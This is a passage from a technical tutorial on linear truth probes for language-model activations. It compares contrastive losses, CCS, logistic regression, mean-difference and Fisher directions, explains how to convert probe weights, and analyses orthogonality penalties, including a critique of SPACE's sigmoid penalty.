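which is lowest when w points along δ or −δ. All three losses therefore begin with the same direction and move away from it only as the weights grow. A strong penalty keeps w close to the mean difference, while a weak one lets the probe adapt to finer details of the training data, including noise.

With the pairwise loss, too strong a penalty leaves the probe with no direction. The gain from separating the classes and the penalty both grow with the square of the weights, so once λ exceeds about ‖δ‖²/4, the best solution is w = 0. In logistic regression, too strong a penalty only shortens the weights, which still point in a useful direction. If a contrastive probe's weights shrink to zero during training, the penalty is the first thing to check.

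### Does a contrastive loss find a better direction?

SPACE doesn't answer this question. Its ablation removes the contrastive loss and the orthogonality loss together, so although the results get worse, we can't tell which of the two was helping. The paper also doesn't compare its probes with logistic regression.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of simple probes. Lee, Seo and Lim used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three datasets of supplied true and false responses: TruthfulQA and the dialogue datasets HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They standardised the activations at the last token and used five-fold cross-validation. The AUROCs below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

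| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CCS, without labels | 0.537 |
| Projection onto the mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference corrected for within-class covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| CLAP, with a supervised contrastive loss | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |

CLAP is the only probe in the table that uses labels in a contrastive loss, and it did worse than penalised logistic regression. The loss may not be the reason, because CLAP also uses an attention network to combine activations from all the layers, has an extra classifier on top, and trained on two-thirds of the data at a time instead of four-fifths. Its designers also intended it for model-generated text. Still, the result shows that combining a contrastive loss with a more elaborate probe doesn't guarantee an improvement over logistic regression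 at one well-chosen layer.

The penalty seems to matter more than the type of probe. Besides the gain from 0.928 to 0.952, Lee and colleagues found that the stronger of two penalties raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957 on chat versions of the models. The exact benefit is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 0.950 for logistic regression without a penalty on the same nine combinations. A neural network that could learn a curved boundary between true and false did no better than the penalised linear probe.

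These numbers apply to supplied answers. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues took the mean difference from supplied TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers written by a Qwen model. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. The mean difference from the model's answers was nearly orthogonal to the original, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. Changing the loss is unlikely to fix a problem this large, because the training examples themselves give a different direction from the model's answers.

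Other comparisons of simple probes also find small differences. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression, the mean difference, a small neural network and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. They trained each on plain statements and tested it on the negated versions, for six topics and eight Llama models. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all four types beat chance on all six, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards the differences between the types were negligible. Beating chance, an AUROC of 0.5, is a weak test, but the pattern suggests that the model matters more than how one fits the probe.

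Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes were not creating the signal. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the four probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and the support vector machine were the most accurate of the same four probe types, the mean difference did reasonably well, and the neural network was weaker.

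What a researcher contrasts can matter a great deal, even without a contrastive loss. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, call their method contrastive because it subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, and then averages these differences over 50 questions. Their comparison method subtracts the activation for an empty answer instead. They used each direction to choose among the four options in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores 25%:

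| Model | Right minus empty | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The differences between right and empty answers were more consistent from question to question than those between right and wrong answers, but they mostly reflected the presence of an answer, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers. The right-minus-wrong direction was not always better. At a deeper layer of the Llama model, the two directions almost coincided, and right-minus-empty did slightly better, at 58.0% against 53.2%. When Armstrong and colleagues trained logistic regression on the same examples, its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the right-minus-wrong direction for every model and task they compared. Fitting a classifier therefore added almost nothing, whereas choosing the contrast carefully changed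 accuracy by up to 39 points.

Most of the performance of CCS also came from the contrast pairs, and very little from its loss. Burns and colleagues replaced the loss with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, applied to the differences within contrast pairs. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2% and this simpler method 70.1%. Another method, which looked for a direction where the differences form two clusters, reached 70.2%. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%.

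EleutherAI showed why the simpler method works so well. If A and B are the projections of the two halves of a pair, then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

If the differences vary widely along a direction, the projections onto it therefore tend to be widely spread, which resembles confidence, and opposite for the two halves of each pair, which resembles consistency. EleutherAI then added terms for labels and for giving paraphrases the same score. It tested the method on models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. The probes were trained on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested on hard questions with "Bob". The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for the method without labels or paraphrases. EleutherAI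 described all the effects as small and the project as largely unsuccessful.

The average scores hide some cases where the loss matters. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7B with nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. With activations from the final full stop, principal component analysis got only 51% on the city statements, while CCS got at least 98%. The second principal component of the differences, which got 97%, was the one related to truth, rather than the direction of greatest variance. But the accuracy of CCS depended on its starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it ranged from 49% to 90% at the answer token.

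Schouten and Bloem then removed one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS normally did well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies between 81% and 100%, while the consistency term alone gave between 60% and 70%. They found that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance. Without it, training can produce a probe along a direction with little variance, where all the probabilities are close to 0.5 and therefore trivially consistent.

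Their alternative dispenses with gradual training. It finds the direction in which the sum of the two halves varies least compared with the halves themselves. For w of length 1, this means minimising

$$\sum_i z_i^+ z_i^-,$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the centred projections of the two halves of pair i. This is the same product that SPACE puts through a sigmoid. SPACE's loss applied only to the two answers to each question is therefore a close relative of CCS, and shares its inability to tell truth from any other feature that differs within the pairs. The new method gives the same answer every time and scored 82% on SNLI. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had earlier tried a loss built from the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves. With one setting it produced nearly the same weights as CCS, and with a better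 setting it was tentatively more accurate.

The new method also ranks all the directions by how strongly the pairs contrast along them, which can reveal a problem with the data. On COPA, a dataset where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top direction was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme projections and found that this direction separated pleasant answers, such as "His guests were gracious", from unpleasant ones, such as "His guests went hungry". The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. Labels shared across questions would have counted against the first direction, since the pleasant answer is not always the right one.

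None of these studies trains SPACE's pairwise loss and logistic regression on the same residual-stream activations, so a contrastive loss might still help in some settings. Testing this takes little extra work once the activations are saved. The researcher would train both probes on the same split and at the same layer, choose each probe's penalty strength on the validation set, and compare AUROCs on the test set. Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty is the better default for labelled statements until a contrastive probe gets a higher AUROC in that test.

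## Reading a direction off the probe weights

Training gives one weight vector w per layer. Scaled to length 1, w is a natural candidate for the truth direction, but papers use that name for two different vectors. Bao and colleagues mean the normal to the plane that separates true activations from false ones, which is w. Li and colleagues also treat the normalised probe weights as a "truthful direction", but they give the mean difference δ as a second natural choice. In real models, δ and w can be more than 60 degrees apart.

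### What the weights describe

A probe's boundary is the set of activations that score zero, and w is perpendicular to it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that the score is an activation's signed distance from the boundary times the length of w, so moving an activation perpendicular to w doesn't change its score. Moving it along w raises the score fastest. But activations don't necessarily move along w when a statement changes from false to true.

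For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and the average activation is (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, so δ = (2, 2). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently with variances 1 and 4, so the within-class covariance Σ_W is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 4). Truth shifts both coordinates equally, but the second is noisier, so a good probe should rely more on the first.

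How well a direction separates the classes depends on the gap between the average scores, divided by the spread of scores within a class:

$$d' = \frac{\langle w, \delta\rangle}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W w}}.$$

If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Weights | Gap | Spread | d′ | AUROC |
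|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), the best probe | 10 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1), the mean difference | 4 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| (1, 0), first coordinate only | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| (0, 1), second coordinate only | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The best weights are 31 degrees from the mean difference. The mean difference does worse than the first coordinate alone because it gives the noisy coordinate too much weight.

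Moving the average false activation, (−1, −1), along δ by the length of δ, about 2.83, takes it to the average true activation, (1, 1), and raises the best probe's score from −5 to 5. Moving it the same distance along (4, 1) instead takes it to about (1.74, −0.31) and raises the score to 6.7. This point scores as more clearly true than the average true statement, although true statements do not usually lie there.

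### The Fisher discriminant and the way back

The weights (4, 1) come from a general formula, the Fisher discriminant. To find the w with the largest d′, set the derivative of d′² with respect to w to zero. After cancelling common factors, this leaves

$$\Sigma_W w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_W w}{\langle w, \delta\rangle}\,\delta.$$

The fraction is just a number, so Σ_W w must point along δ. If Σ_W has an inverse, the solution is

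$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta.$$

In the example, dividing the coordinates of δ by 1 and 4 gives (2, 0.5), which has the same direction as (4, 1). Multiplying (4, 1) by the covariance gives (4, 4), which points along the mean difference again.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) proved a more general version of this for brain recordings. They call w a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data, and they call the way the signal appears in the data its activation pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the data, both classes together. In the example, if the classes are equally large, Σ_h has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5). Multiplying it by (4, 1) gives (9, 9), which points in the same direction as (4, 4).

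In one of their examples, one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), since subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the brain signal. Anyone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second sensor picks up the signal too. The pattern, (1, 0), correctly shows that only the first sensor does. Similarly, if something like sentence length adds noise to the activations, a truth probe's w may include a component that cancels it, even when true and false statements are equally long.

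If false answers are longer on average, the mean difference includes the effect of length. Haufe and colleagues note that patterns cannot separate two processes that occur together, so computing δ instead of w doesn't solve the problem when features of the text predict the label.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, a logistic regression probe reaches the Fisher direction given enough data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) swapped one direction for the other on real activations, and the similarity scores before and after the swap correlated above 0.99 in all eight conditions. The paper predicts larger differences on tasks where the classes overlap more.

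The contrastive losses from the previous section behave similarly under the same Gaussian assumption. On centred, balanced data, SPACE's pairwise loss is also lowest along the Fisher direction, up to sign, because a wider gap between the classes lowers the loss for any given spread of scores. For the difference loss, the covariance of the within-pair differences replaces Σ_W, so the researcher has to multiply the weights by that covariance to recover a mean difference.

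### How far apart the two directions are in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured a series of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. The cosine similarity between the two ends was 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. The choice of direction matters for the final test of the method because they found that steering works better nearer the mean difference.

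In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found similar angles on a different task. They trained 150 logistic-regression probes on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The labels recorded whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning, copied into a run that answers directly, leads to the right answer, rather than whether a statement is true. They computed each probe's activation pattern by multiplying its weights by the covariance. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both models, but between the pattern and the weights it was 0.30 and 0.23. Regularised logistic regression doesn't satisfy the Fisher formula exactly, so the 0.99 is evidence that the conversion still works. Because the two directions are so close, one can usually skip the conversion and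 compute the mean difference directly.

Nobody knows the correct truth direction in a language model, so it is harder to check which vector follows the concept itself. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Navigating Neural Space* by using image networks and concepts they could add themselves, such as a timestamp on a photograph. They ran the same image with and without the concept and recorded how the activations changed. In every convolutional layer of one network, on three datasets, the pattern was closer to this change than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

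The mean difference also depends less on how noise is distributed in a particular dataset. Suppose the variances in the two-coordinate example are swapped in a new dataset, so that the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. The AUROC of (4, 1) falls from 0.94 to 0.81, while that of the mean difference stays at 0.90. Marks and Tegmark apply their covariance correction when the new statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, and use the plain mean difference otherwise.

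The probe weights and the mean difference are both worth saving at every layer, along with their cosine similarity. The weights are better for classifying statements like those in the training set, while the mean difference better describes how activations change between false and true statements.

### Converting the weights

Four steps turn trained weights into a direction that one can compare with others or add to the residual stream.

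**Undo the standardisation.** A probe trained on standardised activations has weights for the standardised coordinates. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, convert them back with

$$\omega_j = \frac{w_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad b_{\text{orig}} = b - \langle \omega, \mu\rangle,$$

where μ and σ are the training means and standard deviations. Take a coordinate with mean 12, standard deviation 2 and a standardised weight of 0.6. An activation of 15 becomes 1.5 and adds 0.9 to the score. In the original coordinates the weight is 0.3, and 0.3·15 − 0.3·12 is again 0.9.

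A mean difference computed on standardised activations needs the opposite correction, multiplying by σ_j. Mixing up the two corrections gives a wrong direction but raises no error. In the running example, dividing the second coordinate by its within-class standard deviation of 2 turns the mean difference into (2, 1). Both coordinates then have within-class variance 1, so the best weights also point along (2, 1). Converting (2, 1) back to the original coordinates gives (2, 2) for the mean difference, which describes a movement of the activation, but (2, 0.5) for the weights, which describe a way of scoring it.

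In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) leave the weights of their logistic-regression probes as they are and standardise each new activation before scoring it. This gives exactly the same scores as converting the weights, but the weights still need converting before they can be compared with a mean difference in the original coordinates.

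If ⟨ω, δ⟩ is negative on the training data, multiplying ω and b by −1 corrects the sign. Using test labels to choose the sign would hide whether the probe ranks new statements backwards.

Dividing ω by its length gives the direction v, which has length 1. Also dividing b by this length turns the score into a distance from the boundary. The original length is worth keeping because probabilities from logistic regression depend on it.

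If v is a direction in an attention head's output before the output matrix Q is applied, as it is for Li and colleagues, adding v to that output adds Qv to the residual stream. Qv is therefore the corresponding direction for moving activations in the residual stream, but using it as probe weights there will generally not reproduce the head probe's scores.

Two orthogonal directions in a head may not stay orthogonal when Q maps them into the residual stream. For example, if Q maps (1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1, 0), the resulting directions are 45 degrees apart. Anyone who needs orthogonal directions in the residual stream therefore has to check the angles after multiplying by Q. SPACE is an exception because its formula takes the "head activations" directly from the residual stream as slices. A direction for one slice can be extended to the full stream by setting the remaining coordinates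 to zero, which preserves all angles.

### When many weight vectors fit equally well

With 2,000 training statements and 4,096 coordinates, the data do not determine w. The differences between training activations span at most 1,999 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,097 in which the training statements don't vary. Adding a vector from these dimensions to w, and adjusting b if necessary, leaves every training score unchanged.

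Suppose the third coordinate is zero in every training activation. The weights (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 100) then give identical training scores. But if a test statement has a value of 0.1 in that coordinate, the second probe's score is 10 points higher. Training alone can't correct this, because the gradient is built from the training activations and never moves the third weight from its random starting value. This matters for SPACE's pairwise loss because, unlike logistic regression, it can't start from zero weights.

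The Fisher formula fails here too. Σ_W has no inverse when there are fewer statements than coordinates, and it is hard to estimate even when there are more. With 4,096 coordinates, estimating it requires about 8.4 million separate numbers, compared with 4,096 for the mean difference. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) points out that inverting this matrix carries its errors into the probe's direction.

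The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one makes more use of the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of the average within-class variance per coordinate, because the scale of activations varies enormously between models. This average was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a λ of 1 would dominate the covariance in Llama and have almost no effect in Gemma. Their best probes had λ close to the average variance. In the two-coordinate example the average is 2.5, which gives weights proportional to (13, 7), 17 degrees from the mean difference, and an AUROC of 0.93.

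When there are too few statements and λ approaches zero, the formula keeps only the part of δ that lies along directions in which statements of the same class do not vary. All true training statements then get one score and all false ones another, a perfect separation that results from having too little data.

For logistic regression, an L2 penalty has a similar effect. It removes any part of w that doesn't change the training scores, since that part adds length without lowering the loss. If the classes are separable and there is no penalty, the weights keep growing, but their direction tends towards the one with the widest margin.

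RAPTOR is a simple way of choosing the penalty. For each layer, Gao and colleagues train logistic regression with a range of penalties, keep the one with the best validation accuracy, and refit on the combined training and validation data. They tested this on six models and six datasets, with topics ranging from facts to sarcasm. At each model's best layer, the tuned probe was on average 3.1 percentage points more accurate than a probe with a fixed penalty and 4.0 points more accurate than the mean difference. The same search works for a contrastive probe. Tuning the penalty still doesn't turn a filter into a pattern. Haufe and colleagues warn that even a filter with only a few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is spread over many coordinates.

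### Do refits give the same direction?

A direction that changes whenever a few training statements change reflects the sample more than the model. Gao and colleagues test for this by retraining the probe 20 times, each time after removing a random 20% of the data, and averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the resulting directions. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median of this average was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The mean difference was more stable than either when averaged over layers.

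Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar gap. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. The median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference in both models.

These figures somewhat overstate the direction's stability because the refits share most of their data. Two samples that each leave out a random 20% have about 80% of their statements in common. Training on two separate halves is a stricter test, although each probe then has less data. As with the train-test split, the researcher should remove whole facts or questions, since leaving in close copies of a removed statement makes the refits agree more.

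Gao and colleagues also give a rough way to interpret the cosine. Suppose each refit is the sum of a component of length α along the best possible probe direction and independent noise of length s at right angles to it. Then

$$\cos(\text{refit}, \text{best}) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + s^2}}, \qquad \cos(\text{refit}_1, \text{refit}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + s^2}.$$

The cosine between two probes fit on separate data is about the square of each probe's cosine with the best direction, meaning the one that best predicts the labels. If the two probes have a cosine of 0.64 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.8 with that direction. A probe can be stable across refits even if it has learned answer length instead of truth, because answer length may also predict the labels.

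Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and 0.088 in a head with 128. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six times the typical random value in the residual stream, but barely above it in a head.

This baseline is often too low, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over 25 directions, the mean differences from two random labellings would have a typical cosine of 1/√25 = 0.2, regardless of how many coordinates the model has. Retraining the probe on several random shufflings of the labels and comparing the resulting directions gives a baseline that accounts for this.

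Refits can also disagree as directions while giving nearly the same scores. Add a third coordinate with variance 0.01 to the running example, and suppose two refits give the weights (4, 1, 3) and (4, 1, −3). Their cosine is only 0.31, yet their scores within each class have a correlation of 0.99, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. Weighting the cosine by the within-class covariance gives this correlation directly:

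$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma_W w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma_W w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma_W w_2}}.$$

Either refit would work as a detector on similar data, but neither set of weights gives a reliable direction for steering.

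## Keeping several probes at a layer orthogonal

Training a second probe the same way as the first usually reproduces the first. With an L2 penalty, logistic regression has a single best solution, so ten probes trained from different random starts all end up with the same weights. An orthogonality constraint gives each probe a different direction by keeping the weight vectors at right angles, so that ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ = 0 for any two different probes i and j.

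Truth Forest and SPACE use the constraint to avoid such duplicates. Wang and colleagues expect each probe to capture a separate, complementary feature. Other researchers want to map a whole subspace, meaning all the directions made by combining a few basic ones. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) looks for up to five orthogonal directions in the residual stream such that any mixture of them with non-negative weights changes a model's yes-or-no answers about simple facts. The paper calls the set of these mixtures a cone. The constraint can also keep a truth probe away from a known source of interference, such as writing style.

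### Ways to impose right angles

The simplest method is to train one probe, remove its direction from the data and train another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed this method, iterative nullspace projection, to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For truth probes it works as follows:

1. Train a probe and scale its weights to length 1, which gives v.
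2. Replace every activation h with h − ⟨v, h⟩v, on which the first probe always scores zero.
3. Train the next probe on these new activations, and repeat.

In the two-coordinate example, the best probe has weights (4, 1). Removing its direction turns the activation (2, 1) into about (−0.12, 0.47), which is a multiple of (−1, 4). Every other activation also becomes a multiple of (−1, 4), so this is the only direction left for a second probe. With more coordinates, the second probe has more directions to choose from, but it still comes out orthogonal to the first if its weights start at zero, because training builds the weights from the projected activations. A random start can leave a component along the removed direction v that has no effect on the training scores, and the researcher should subtract it after training.

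Removing directions one at a time by repeated multiplication accumulates rounding errors, so Ravfogel and colleagues save all the weight vectors and recompute the whole projection from them in each round.

Another option is to train all the probes together and make them orthogonal again after every step. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) does this for directions that make a model refuse a request. It uses Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which keeps the direction of the first vector and removes each later vector's overlap with the earlier ones. Applied to (4, 1) and (0, 1), it keeps (4, 1) and turns (0, 1) into (−0.24, 0.94), again the direction (−1, 4). In the reverse order, it keeps (0, 1) and turns (4, 1) into (4, 0). Because the result depends on the order, the most accurate probe should go first.

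One can also build the constraint into the probe. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CARE, which trains an unrestricted vector but subtracts the part of it that lies along another vector before using it in the probe. This keeps the two vectors from duplicating each other without reducing what they can express together, since they span the same plane before and after the subtraction.

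These methods give exact right angles. A penalty is looser: it adds a term to the loss that grows as the weight vectors overlap. Chen and colleagues use the absolute inner product in Truth Forest:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \left|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\right|.$$

They train three probes per head, one after another. The loss is cross-entropy plus this penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and an L2 penalty, with a weight of 0.0001. They use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, because later probes are harder to fit, and they run it for at most 20 iterations.

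The other common choice is to penalize the squared overlap. The difference matters when the main loss is lower for overlapping probes. Suppose that increasing the inner product c of two unit vectors lowers the main loss at a rate of 0.02. An absolute penalty of 0.05|c| rises faster than that at any overlap, so the probes stay at right angles. A squared penalty of 0.05c² is almost flat near zero, so the total loss is lowest at c = 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees. Reducing the overlap to 0.01 would require raising the penalty weight from 0.05 to 1. However, the absolute penalty has a kink at zero, so plain gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across it.

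Both penalties should use cosines instead of raw inner products. Otherwise a probe can lower the penalty by shrinking its weights. The inner product of two vectors at 60 degrees is 0.5 if both have length 1, but 0.005 if both have length 0.1. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) squares the cosine for this reason in a method that steers several attributes at once.

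Probes trained with an orthogonality penalty may still overlap. In Truth Forest, Chen and colleagues noticed that heads with a higher orthogonality loss tended slightly to have more accurate probes. Some later probes may therefore be accurate partly because they overlap with the first. Applying Gram–Schmidt after training and measuring the AUROC again would show how much of their accuracy depends on this overlap.

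### SPACE's penalty does not favour right angles

SPACE puts the inner product through a sigmoid instead:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \sigma(\langle w_i, w_j\rangle).$$

Wang and colleagues say this penalty encourages orthogonality, but it is lowest when the vectors are not orthogonal. The table compares the penalties for two vectors of length 1.

| Penalty | Same direction | 60 degrees | Right angles | Opposite |
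|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE's sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Absolute | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The sigmoid penalty keeps falling as the angle between two vectors grows past 90 degrees, and it is lowest when they are opposite. If their length isn't limited, it can fall even further. For example, two opposite vectors of length 10 have an inner product of −100 and a penalty of almost zero. Three unit vectors at right angles have a total penalty of 1.50, but the total is lowest, at 1.13, when they lie in a single plane 120 degrees apart. Each vector is then minus the sum of the other two, so the three probes cover only two dimensions.

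Opposite vectors carry the same information, because one score is the other with its sign reversed. In Truth Forest, cross-entropy would at least prevent two probes from becoming opposites, since a reversed probe gets the labels wrong. SPACE's pairwise loss can't prevent this if each probe has its own projection, because the loss is the same for a probe and its reverse. For two unit-length probes, SPACE's combined loss is therefore lowest when one probe is the best single direction and the other is its reverse. This gives both probes the lowest possible contrastive loss and also minimises the penalty.

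The changing weight on the penalty does not help. SPACE sets it to

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0\left(1 + p\,\frac{\|\nabla_{w_i} L_{\text{orth}}\|^2}{\|\nabla L_{\text{orth}}\|_{\max}}\right),$$

where p is a scaling factor, the numerator is the squared length of the penalty's gradient for one probe and the denominator is the largest gradient among the probes. The aim is to apply the constraint more strongly when the probes need it. But the sigmoid is steepest at zero. For two unit vectors the gradient has length 0.25 at right angles and 0.20 when they coincide, so with λ₀ = p = 1 the weight is 1.25 at right angles and 1.20 for exact duplicates. The rule thus pushes hardest when the probes are already orthogonal, and pushes them towards opposite directions.

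SPACE may have worked in spite of this, or its code may differ from the printed formula. Anyone reimplementing the method can replace the penalty with the squared cosine:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \left(\frac{\langle w_i, w_j\rangle}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}\right)^2.$$

This penalty is zero when two probes are at right angles and equally high when they point in the same or opposite directions. The probes need to start from different random weights, because probes with identical weights get identical gradients and would never separate.

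### What joint training can identify

Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the projection in their pairwise loss is one probe's score or the list of all the probes' scores. In the second case, correcting the penalty still leaves a problem. Stack the k weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, so that Wh is the list of scores for activation h. The loss then depends on inner products of the form

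$$\langle Wh_i, Wh_j\rangle = h_i^\top W^\top W h_j.$$

Now rotate the list of scores by multiplying W by a k × k rotation matrix R. Since RᵀR is the identity,

$$(RW)^\top(RW) = W^\top R^\top R\,W = W^\top W,$$

and the loss doesn't change, as with the supervised contrastive loss.

The matrix W whose rows are the probes can be written as W = UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and D is zero off its diagonal. Multiplying W on the left by Uᵀ leaves DVᵀ, whose rows are at right angles. Any trained set of probes therefore has an orthogonal counterpart with exactly the same loss. The constraint doesn't exclude any subspace; it only chooses a basis, a set of axes for describing the same subspace.

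*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) applies this argument to probes that predict how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. These probes measure distances between projected word vectors, so U cancels in the same way. On BERT, the orthogonal probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.842 with the true distances, compared with 0.843 for the unconstrained probe. The orthogonal probe was somewhat worse at memorising random trees (0.220 against 0.242), which is an advantage in a probe. Since the two probes can represent the same distances, this difference must come from how training proceeds.

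If the orthogonal rows can have any length, their lengths help identify them. A typical solution has one long row and one short row, and mixing them with a rotation matrix would usually make them no longer orthogonal. But if all the rows must also have length 1, every rotation satisfies the constraint, so training determines the subspace but not the individual directions inside it.

In the two-coordinate example, two orthogonal unit vectors always span the plane. The table below lists one pair per row, and all the pairs have the same contrastive loss.

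| First direction | AUROC | Second direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.94 | (−1, 4) | 0.70 |
| (1, 0) | 0.92 | (0, 1) | 0.76 |
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | (−1, 1) | 0.50 |

The random start determines which pair someone gets, so they might report one truth direction from the pair in the last row or two from the middle pair.

Giving each probe its own pairwise loss only partly removes the ambiguity. While the projections are small, a unit-length probe w lowers its loss in proportion to ⟨w, δ⟩², where δ is the mean difference. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of these squares over a set of orthogonal probes depends only on the subspace they span. Two probes at 45 degrees to δ, one on each side, therefore lower the total loss as much as one probe along δ and one perpendicular to it that detects nothing.

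Training the probes in sequence avoids the problem, because the first probe can be fitted to the best direction without constraint. Another solution is to train the probes for different purposes. CARE trains one direction on examples from several contexts, such as direct and role-play prompts, and adds an orthogonal direction for each context. Karlekar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and suitable loss weights, this recovers the true shared and context-specific directions in a simple model. The proof assumes that the true directions are orthogonal, that the context-specific ones cancel out when combined with suitable weights, and that noise is equally strong in every direction. Activations do not satisfy the last assumption.

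They also tried data in which the context-specific directions had a cosine of −0.8 with the shared one. Every version of CARE, using both directions, was over 99% accurate when they reversed the link between context and label, compared with 95.8% for the best single direction. Forcing the learned directions to be orthogonal did little harm because combining them could still reproduce the true ones. Logistic regression followed by a separate orthogonal correction for each context did as well, at 99.5%. These data were partly synthetic, and the real tasks in the paper were grammar, refusal and toxicity, not truth.

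After joint training without such roles, the subspace is what one should compare between refits. If one refit gives unit vectors v₁, …, v_k and another gives u₁, …, u_k, each set orthogonal, a suitable measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle v_i, u_j\rangle^2.$$

The overlap between two subspaces is 1 when they coincide, even if none of their individual probe vectors match. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the overlap averages k/d. With three probes, that average is 0.023 in a head with 128 coordinates and 0.0007 in a residual stream with 4,096.

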